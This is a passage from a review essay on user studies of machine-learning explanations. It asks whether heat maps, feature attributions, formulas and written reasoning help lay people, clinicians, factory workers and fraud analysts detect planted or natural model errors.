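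To show this without participants, they compared a model that relies on a signal such as the tag with a sound one, on images with the signal and without it. For heat maps they used structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. They defined three measures:

- Known-signal detection is the similarity between the faulty model's map of a tagged image and an ideal map that is bright only on the tag. High is good.
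- Cause for concern is the similarity between the faulty model's map of an untagged image and the sound model's map of the same image. High is bad, because it means that the faulty model looks normal on images without the tag.
- False alarm is the similarity between the sound model's map of a tagged image and the faulty model's map of it. High is bad here too, because the sound model then looks as if it relied on the tag.

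As a rule of thumb, they treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The hand X-ray results include a fourth method, Guided Backpropagation, which calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
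| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blurred background, known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

When a model relies on a tag in the image, the maps highlight the tag reasonably well, but the maps of a sound model highlight it too. Adebayo and colleagues compared the sound model's maps with the ideal map of the tag and found similarities between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Guided Backpropagation finds the tag best but is also the most prone to false alarms. None of the methods reveals the blurred background, even to someone who is looking for it.

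The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. The paper takes them to mean that an engineer who looks only at untagged X-rays would get no warning. But for three of the four methods the similarity is below 0.4, so by the paper's rule of thumb the faulty model's maps look quite different from the sound model's. I expect some of that difference would appear between any two models, since training from a different random start can also change the maps. The paper would need to compare pairs of sound models to show how much of the difference is due to the tag. The engineer couldn't compare the faulty model's maps with a sound model's anyway, because she has only one model.

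The stronger argument is that a heat map divides importance among the things in one picture, so a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag. Someone who already suspects the tag will pull up a tagged X-ray and look at the corner, but anyone else will see a tagged X-ray only by chance. If one X-ray in 50 has a tag and a person looks at 20 maps, the chance of seeing at least one tagged image is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

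Concept scores have a similar problem. Adebayo and colleagues calculated scores for the finger joints, wrist and forearm bones that radiologists inspect to judge a child's bone age. These scores did not differ reliably between the faulty model and the sound one. Only a score for the tag itself revealed the fault. Some methods cut images into pieces and test each piece as a possible concept, to save the user from having to think of the tag. When the researchers tried this, the software isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

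With lists of influential training examples, the user must start from a tagged X-ray to get a list full of other tagged X-rays. A common check on such lists can be misleading. It counts how many of the top training examples share the test image's class, and a high count is supposed to show that the model has learned something sensible. Because the tag goes with a single class, the count rises when the model relies on the tag, which makes the faulty model look better than the sound one.

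Even when the fault is known, the choice of explanation method matters. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes in front of a coast and cats in a bedroom. It classified 90% of the backgrounds correctly without any object, but only 58% of the objects without a background, so it relied mainly on the background. The maps from Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.25 to an ideal map of the background, while a variant that also averages over noisy copies of the picture reached 0.81. Integrated Gradients had scored 0.70 on the bird-and-dog network in 2020, so a method that does well on one model may not do well on another.

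### Data scientists with faulty tables

The studies described above used pictures, and most of their participants did not inspect models for a living. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020) watched 11 data scientists work with a table of 1994 US census data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a model that adds up one curve per feature, which lets a user inspect each curve separately.

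The researchers had put several faults into the data, based on interviews about what goes wrong in practice. To imitate badly handled missing values, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average for the whole table. The model learned that 38-year-olds are unusually well paid, so its predictions spiked at that age. Four of the 11 participants identified the problem. Other researchers later repeated this task with simulated experts. Education appeared in the table twice, once in words and once as a number, which split its importance between two features and made each look minor. Three participants noticed the duplication, three noticed that the categories for working hours were arbitrary, and one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same thing. Across the four faults, the participants made 11 of a possible 44 catches.

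The participants had a strong hint, because the researchers asked directly about each affected feature, for example how age related to income. They knew where to look but not what was wrong there, so the task fell somewhere between looking for a known fault and looking for an unknown one. Unlike the untagged X-rays, the charts showed the spike, so most of these misses were failures to interpret what was on the screen.

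With only 11 participants, four catches are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 11% to 69%. Every participant also had one of the tools, so the study can't show whether people would have found fewer faults without them. Kaur and colleagues had more evidence about how people used the tools, because they followed up with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying the model although they had noticed something suspicious, even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

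Experienced data scientists may be more cautious than novices without being better at reading the charts. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists SHAP charts and a table of Titanic passengers. On ten questions about the model's outputs, the novices averaged 81% and the experts 74%. The difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute it to working style, saying that novices went through the charts thoroughly while experts came with their own hypotheses and skimmed. The questions tested how well people interpreted the outputs, so the study does not repeat the test of whether data scientists catch planted faults. But it gives little reason to expect experts to catch more faults by reading the charts better.

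### Tools that collect the mistakes

If the hard part is finding the right images, software could find them. Slice discovery algorithms sort a model's mistakes into groups of similar images, called slices, and a person then tries to say what each group has in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested two of these algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, with 15 computer-science students. The model detected objects such as trains and giraffes in ordinary photos. For each slice, a student saw 20 images and described the kind of image on which the model seemed to do badly, such as broccoli on a pizza. For comparison, some slices were random samples of the model's mistakes.

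The errors were natural, so there was no planted fault to check the hypotheses against. The researchers tested each hypothesis by finding more images that matched its description and measuring the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general. They could test 136 of the 180 hypotheses this way. Of these, 35% were correct with random mistakes, 49% with PlaneSpot, and 73% with Domino. Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant.

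This result is better than those of most of the heat-map studies, and the test was harder than a rating because the students had to name the problem. But even with Domino, more than a quarter of their hypotheses were wrong, and they had no good way to tell which. Checking how many images fitted the description didn't help much. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. One reason may be that the algorithms pick out mistakes. A student who sees a page of missed trains in the snow will blame the snow, even if the model finds most other snowy trains. The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three looked at each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices that the algorithms produced.

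Because the errors were natural, the study can't be used to calculate a catch rate. Slice discovery also can help only with faults that cause mistakes in the available data. The engineer's test X-rays carry the same tags as the training data, so the tag helps the model get them right. The software would have mistakes to collect only if she tested the model on X-rays where the tag and the diagnosis disagree.

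## Experiments with lay participants whose knowledge is controlled

The testers in the dog-breed studies knew enough about dogs to judge many models by their labels alone. Knowledge like this can hide both the value of a good explanation and the harm of a bad one. Random assignment spreads it evenly across the groups but doesn't remove it.

Some researchers therefore choose a task on which lay people all start at about the same level. It can be an everyday task that most people do moderately well, such as guessing a stranger's age, or an invented task that is new to everyone. An invented task gives more control, because participants can rely only on the explanation, but it is less like real work.

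### Seeing the model's formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants priced apartments, most of them with the help of a model. The model was a formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, square foot and so on. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the price it produced. The researchers also varied whether the model appeared to use two features or eight. The predicted prices were the same either way, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

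The formula's weakness is that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. The researchers therefore invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Participants who saw the formula could have worked out why its price was far too high, and the researchers expected them to correct it more than participants who did not see the formula.

Participants who saw the model's formula corrected its error less than those who didn't. In the first experiment, which had 998 people in the four groups with a model, those who saw the formula priced the apartment at about $1.43 million on average, compared with about $1.31 million for those who didn't. The effect was small, about 0.19 standard deviations. It was larger in the second experiment (about 0.34), which scaled the prices down to normal American levels, and in the fourth (about 0.37). The third experiment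 found no difference.

On ten ordinary apartments, participants who saw the two-feature formula followed the model about as closely as those with an eight-feature black box. Their final estimates differed from the model's price by an average of $155,000 and $151,000, respectively. The formula did harm where the model was badly wrong, which looks more like a loss of sensitivity to errors than a general drop in suspicion.

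The two-feature formula also made the model much easier to predict. Participants who saw it were off by $132,000 on average when guessing the model's price, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. However, they were no better at catching the model's mistake.

### Good, bad and empty explanations

The formula described the model accurately. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested what happens when the explanation is bad. They asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photos. Most groups had help from a network about as accurate as a person. Every group with a heat map saw predictions from the same network, so only the quality of the map varied.

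The real maps mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth. A second set came from a faulty network that the researchers had trained on photos whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often highlighted the wall. A third set showed random blobs near the edge of the photo.

| What participants saw | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Photo only | 10.0 |
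| Photo and prediction | 8.4 |
| Photo, prediction and real map | 8.0 |
| Photo, prediction and map from the faulty network | 8.5 |
| Photo, prediction and random map | 8.7 |

The prediction helped, but none of the maps made a further statistically significant difference. The study had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference. Participants rated the real maps 5.37 out of 7 for how reasonable and easy to understand they were, and the random ones 4.71. Another group saw no map, but the researchers introduced the model to them as an AI called Pat and showed them a picture of it. That group's average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the real maps.

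The predictions came from the sound network in every group, so anyone who rejected them because of a bad map would probably have guessed worse. Agreeing with the model therefore doesn't show that people were careless. One participant sensibly relied on the predictions anyway, writing that the AI was bad at recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Chu and colleagues looked separately at photos where the prediction was far off, and bad maps did not significantly reduce agreement there either. The estimates are imprecise, though, and across all photos random maps could have pushed guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the model's.

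Participants in that study could judge a face without any map. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed this option by showing 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that took up 30 of its 200 points, among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map marked where to look but not whether the feature was a peak or a valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

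The researchers varied how correct the explanation was by shifting the highlighted stretch sideways to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true feature. A shift of only nine points reduced the coverage to 70%.

| Correctness of the map | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
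| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Baer and colleagues interpret this as a sudden drop at a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. But the averages fall by 6.6 percentage points, then 8.1, then 1.9, which is also consistent with a steady decline that levels off at the floor of 50%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2.

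The individual scores are better evidence for a step. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others stayed near chance. With the 70% and 55% maps, nobody got above 75%. Participants seem to have either worked out how to use the map or failed to, and bad maps reduced the number who succeeded.

So the correctness of an explanation can matter a lot when people have nothing else to rely on. But the simulated AI never made a mistake, so the study can't show whether better maps help people catch errors. And 11 of the 23 good predictors couldn't name the pattern behind the AI's answers. That would seriously handicap people looking for a spurious signal, because they have to know what the model relies on before they can object to it.

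An explanation can also be true but carry no information, in which case researchers call it placebic. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared placebic explanations with useful ones in a chess lesson. When a participant made a wrong move in a practice puzzle, the program recommended the best move. One group also got an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Another got a placebic one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got no explanation. All participants then solved test puzzles without help, with higher scores given for fewer moves and less time.

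| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People with actionable explanations did significantly better on the test than people with empty ones, but not significantly better than people with none. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought the program explained its moves, so a study using only the questionnaire would have missed the advantage over empty explanations. Similarly, in the experiment with the curves, 37% of the people with the worst maps said they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were barely better than guesses.

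The chess result needs replication. Shymanski and colleagues excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, which left 70 people. With about 32 people per group, the questionnaire could easily have missed a moderate difference. The recommended moves were also always right, so the study measures learning rather than error detection. One of its main predictions, that empty explanations would satisfy people more than no explanation, failed. However, Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier small study of a nutrition app in which empty explanations raised trust about as much as real ones.

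### Overload, persuasion and the cost of checking

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that seeing a correct formula made people worse at correcting the price because of information overload, with the numbers on the screen drawing attention away from the strange apartment. In their fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message made people correct the price more, and the gap between those with and without the formula disappeared. For an even stranger apartment of 350 square feet, a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations remained, but it was not statistically significant. The third experiment is also consistent with this explanation, because its participants priced every apartment before they saw the model and so had already looked at each one properly.

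I'm not fully convinced by this account. The message also asked people to consider the unusual layout, which is close to telling them to depart from the model's price, so it might have closed the gap whatever the cause. If the account were right, more numbers should also do more harm. The eight-feature formula did make people worse at predicting the model's prices and at pricing ordinary apartments, but the number of features had no strong effect on how well they corrected the bad price. People may instead have anchored on their own guess of the model's price, which stayed on the screen in the first two experiments. But that can't fully explain the harm, which remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guess.

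Persuasion is another possible mechanism. An explanation may make an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) describe a study in which people predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Their analysis covers 283 people, who got no explanation, coloured highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a text. These are the rates at which people gave up their own answer when the AI disagreed:

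| Participants | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 77% | 73% |
| Text explanation, experience with AI | 51% | 37% |

If we treat a switch to a correct suggestion as a hit and a switch to a wrong one as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.1 for the novices with text and 0.4 for the experienced group. Novices with text were almost as likely to switch to a wrong suggestion as to a correct one. Spillner and colleagues present these subgroup figures as exploratory. They also changed the AI between rounds of the study, so comparing text with no explanation partly means comparing two AIs.

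The real heat maps did not move age guesses significantly closer to the model's prediction, and the two-feature formula did not move people's estimates significantly closer to the model's price on ordinary apartments (in the statistical sense). Both effects would be expected if explanations were persuasive in general. Persuasion may depend on fluent prose and readers who are new to AI.

Participants often barely read the explanations, which limited how much the content could persuade them. In the drop-out study, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45% of cases. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to pick the wrong answer, and 87% didn't follow it. People had reasons besides laziness to skip the explanation, because the case was easy, the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and people generally spent about half as long on suggestions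 that agreed with them as on those that didn't. Final answers that took under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds.

This behaviour makes sense if people read an explanation only when they expect it to be worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) use this idea to explain overreliance in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People can accept the AI's answer without effort, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance when checking with it takes much less effort than doing the task, and do little when both take about the same.

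In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

- In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), which people can easily solve themselves, the path did not reduce overreliance. In large ones (50 by 50) it did. The researchers had also expected a benefit in medium mazes (25 by 25) and did not find one.
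- When the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to follow, people overrelied about as much as with no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The last result is relevant to the apartment experiments because their participants received a flat fee and so had no money at stake when they decided whether to correct a price.

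The effort of checking also explains why the heat maps of faces didn't help. People took about six seconds to guess an age, and a map can't save much of that time. By the same reasoning, the apartment formula should also be useless, since knowing how the model prices a bathroom doesn't reveal what the apartment is worth. But this doesn't explain why the formula did harm, so something like overload must still play a part.

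Lack of effort doesn't explain the novices' results in the drop-out study either. People with text explanations spent about four times as long on the AI's suggestion as people with none. Some of that time went to reading the explanation, but the novices evidently made some effort and still could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones. Similarly, in the curves task, the map was the only practical way to do the task, yet more than half of the people with perfect maps got less than 80% right. Many of them may have been willing to use the explanation but unable to.

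I think the mazes differ from the other tasks in a way that Vasconcelos and colleagues don't emphasise enough. A path through a wall proves that the suggested exit is wrong, and anyone can see the wall. A bright patch around someone's eyes is just as easy to see, but it fits almost any age. The hospital tag falls in between, because a heat map that highlights it is quick to read but is evidence against the model only to someone who knows the tag has nothing to do with arthritis.

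## Experiments with working experts

Explanations helped workers in one factory a great deal. They helped doctors and fraud analysts much less, although these experts know what matters in an X-ray or a card payment and so should gain more from explanations than lay people did with ages and apartment prices. Some explanations also made doctors more willing to accept bad advice.

### Good and bad explanations of chest X-rays

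Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested 85 medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion appeared alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. A model trained on real radiology reports generated the written explanations. The researchers presented the four conditions as four different AIs, but one classifier made all the suggestions.

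Kayser and colleagues had three expert radiologists check 160 of the model's suggestions, then selected 80 so that 30% were wrong. Only the frequency of errors was artificial. The errors were the model's own, so they were as subtle as the ones this kind of model really makes. The drawback is that the correct answers are less certain than with planted errors. Chance-corrected agreement between the radiologists was only 0.45 to 0.50 out of 1, so some participants who "missed" an error may have had a defensible opinion.

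The radiologists also rated how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation can be good even when the suggestion is wrong, for example if the text describes a real shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. It can also be poor when the suggestion is right, for example if the heat map highlights the wrong part of the lung. In the table, an explanation counts as good if its rating was in the upper half. Differences are in percentage points.

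| Suggestion | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Any | Accuracy with text was 6.2 points lower than with a heat map and 7.3 lower than with both |
| Wrong | Good | People with text agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than people with no explanation |
| Right | Poor | Accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with a heat map and 5.7 higher than with both |
| Right with a good explanation, or wrong with a poor one | | Accuracy was 83.6% with both, 79.1% with a heat map, 77.3% with no explanation and 76.5% with text |
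| Right with a poor explanation, or wrong with a good one | | Heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and both together by 3.9 (not quite significant) |

Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. Some of the differences in the table are also no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of showing text and heat map together (fourth row) still is.

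Text alone mostly made people more likely to accept suggestions. They accepted 67.3%, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This hurt them when the suggestion was wrong and helped them when a right suggestion came with poor reasons, so text seems to have changed their response bias more than their sensitivity. People could compare heat maps with the picture, and a map that highlighted the wrong area made them doubt the suggestion, which helped when the suggestion was wrong and hurt when it was right.

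Whether explanations help overall therefore depends on how often their quality matches the quality of the advice. This model usually gave poor explanations for its wrong suggestions. But the researchers chose cases so that every level of explanation quality was about equally common, which probably made misleading explanations more common in the study than in ordinary use. Text and heat maps together might therefore help doctors more in practice than they did here, though they might do worse with a model that writes convincing reasons for wrong diagnoses.

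Participants' preferences did not reliably indicate which explanations helped them. They ranked text first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, when it was equally accurate with both.

Written reasons helped more in an experiment with fully trained radiologists, though probably not by exposing errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI images. A control group worked alone. The others received one of three kinds of help from the language model GPT-4: a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The help included GPT-4's naturally occurring errors. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were more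 accurate than the control group by 12.2 percentage points and more accurate than the group given a bare diagnosis by 7.2.

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Part of the reasoning's advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. The list of five diagnoses did the most harm, since radiologists adopted its first entry 63% to 80% of the time when that entry was wrong. The rates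 for wrong diagnoses are based on only four to seven cases per format, a common problem in studies that rely on a model's own mistakes.

### A planted bias in a hospital model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, planted the errors, and their study comes closest to the engineer's problem with the hospital tag. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, lab results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

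The clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI input, to measure how well they did alone. They saw a standard AI model's predictions for three of the next six patients and a biased model's predictions for the other three. A randomly chosen 226 clinicians also saw a heat map on the X-ray, and 231 saw only the predictions.

Each bias followed a simple pattern. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A copy of the trial registration on Syfrah describes another that always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more and used the standard model's predictions for the other two diagnoses. This table adds the reported changes to the clinicians' accuracy without AI.

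| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points with the biased model. Heat maps recovered 2.3 of those points, but this gain was not significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit from heat maps against such a bias. Even a gain of 7.2 points, however, would have left clinicians about four points worse off than without any AI.

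The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that most of the loss came from a drop in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. This is what one would expect if they followed a model that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone over 80.

The researchers intended the heat maps to reveal the bias. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the condition, and that the team expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions. For patients over 80, for example, the map pointed to low bone density. To work out the bias from this, a clinician has to see that the model is using the bones, remember that low bone density is common in old age, and infer that the model treats old age as a sign of pneumonia. Few clinicians seem to have taken the much simpler step of distrusting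 any pneumonia diagnosis that wasn't based on the lungs.

The maps made the planted error visible by missing the relevant areas, so the clinicians' poor result must mean that they overlooked the maps, misread them, or didn't count them against the diagnosis. The accuracy figures aren't enough to determine which. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern across patients.

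Two studies from 2026 gave participants deliberately wrong advice and measured more than whether they accepted it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. People can evidently doubt advice and follow it anyway. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) gave participants 24 chest X-rays and reversed the AI's recommendation on six of them, keeping the wrong ones plausible enough to need checking. Eye tracking can show whether a person looked at the evidence before accepting a recommendation, which Jabbour and colleagues couldn't tell. According to the paper's title, verifiable explanations support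 this kind of checking, though a person can look in the right place and still accept the wrong answer.

### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations for experts comes from a Siemens electronics factory. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, recruited an entire shift of factory workers, who made 9,600 judgements. Each worker had 35 minutes to sort pictures of 200 products into faultless and defective, a task copied from work done at the factory. Each picture appeared next to a picture of a faultless product and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. The only difference between the two conditions was that one added a heat map marking where the AI suspected a defect.

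In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either an AI score alone or a score and a heat map. Both experiments assigned people to groups at random, and both groups saw the same scores, so any difference between the groups is due to the heat map.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective items people identify and the share of sound items they pass. The d′ and c values in the table are rough because they are calculated from the groups' average rates.

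| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Wrong predictions overruled (catch rate) | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Right predictions overruled (false-alarm rate) | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| d′ | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

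In the factory, the heat map made workers much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones without changing how suspicious they were, as a good explanation should. Workers in both groups took about five seconds per product, so the heat map did not slow them down.

The radiologists' balanced accuracy also improved, by 4.7 points, because they overruled fewer of the AI's correct predictions. They caught slightly fewer of its errors, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The heat map had little effect on their sensitivity and made them more willing to agree with the AI. The result is good news for a hospital that wants more accurate readings, but it is at best neutral on whether explanations help experts catch errors, which readers wouldn't expect from the paper's title.

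The wrong predictions were the AI's own. The reported percentages are consistent with only five errors in each experiment: two missed defects and three false alarms in the factory, and two missed lesions and three false alarms in radiology. If so, factory workers caught the AI's errors in 95 of 110 chances without the heat map and 126 of 130 with it. A worker with the map made about ten fewer mistakes in 200 products than one without. Only about half a mistake of that difference came from catching more of the AI's errors. The rest came from overruling the AI less often when it was right.

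An error rate of 2.5% is realistic for a factory, and people who rarely see an error may be less alert than people who see one in every three cases. But five pictures are weak evidence for a claim about catching errors in general. The researchers would have learned more about the catch rate by planting 30 errors of different kinds, though the task would then have been less like an ordinary working day.

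### Fraud analysts and the cost of a mistake

Amarasinghe and colleagues tried to meet all their own requirements for a realistic study and found no benefit from explanations. They worked with an online shop whose fraud model scores every order for risk. The system automatically approves most low-risk orders and declines most high-risk ones. Most orders in the middle go to analysts, who can approve, decline, or escalate them to a senior colleague.

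All three of the shop's analysts took part. They reviewed 500 past orders in each of seven conditions, and about 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in their normal work. In one condition they saw only the order details, and in another they also saw the model's score. Three conditions added an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for such models. Each explanation listed the six most influential features, with those that pointed to an honest order in green and those that pointed to fraud in red. The last two conditions used uninformative explanations, one with features picked at random and one with irrelevant features such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

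Counting correct decisions would treat a $20 order like a $2,000 one, and an honest customer turned away like a thief let through. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned. For an order of value v, their assumptions are:

- An honest order that goes through is worth 4v, made up of the sale itself and future business worth three times as much.
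- Declining an honest order costs 0.8v on average. The shop has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business, and 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8.
- Approving a fraudulent order costs 3v, for the refund, the goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

This gives

percent dollar regret = (0.8 × value of honest orders declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest orders).

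The paper's printed formula adds the cost of fraud as −3, which would make missed frauds reduce the regret. By definition, the sign should be a plus. Suppose an analyst handles 20 orders of $100, of which three are fraudulent. She declines two honest orders, which costs $160, and approves one fraud, which costs $300. The honest orders could have been worth $6,800, so her regret is $460 / $6,800, or 6.8%. An escalated order adds no regret, because the researchers assume the senior colleague gets it right, but it adds ten minutes to the decision time.

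| What analysts saw | Regret | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 s |
| Model score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 s |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 s |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 s |
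| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 s |

The score saved time, mostly because analysts escalated 2.2% of the orders instead of 5.9%. Compared with the score alone, none of the explanations significantly improved regret, correct decisions or frauds caught. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Yet analysts said "I'm sure" over ten percentage points more often with the real explanations than with the score alone.

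The choice of measure matters because LIME has both the highest share of correct decisions and the highest regret. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every order unread would be right 85% of the time, which is better than any row in the table. If honest and fraudulent orders had the same average value, her regret would be about 13%.

The share of fraud that analysts caught fell from 49% to about 39% with explanations, but this does not show that the explanations made them miss more. With some 75 frauds per condition, a drop of ten points could be chance, and the drop was just as large with random features. The conditions also ran in a fixed order, with the empty explanations last. The analysts approved more and more orders, from 72% in the first condition to about 86% in the last two, so they may just have become more lenient.

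The model gives these orders a middling score because it can't classify them as fraudulent or legitimate, so an analyst has to decide them herself. These scores were not planted and, in a sense, are not errors. A planted fault, such as a model that treats one honest region as high-risk, would have tested whether analysts can use an explanation to find a mistake.

Jesus and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested the same three analysts and three explanation methods, and reported that explanations improved accuracy. In that study, half the orders were fraudulent, analysts couldn't escalate, and all mistakes counted the same. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions at once and also used more orders, so nobody can say which change removed the benefit, or whether the original result was due to chance. Other researchers have since repeated the study with simulated experts.

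### Why the results differ

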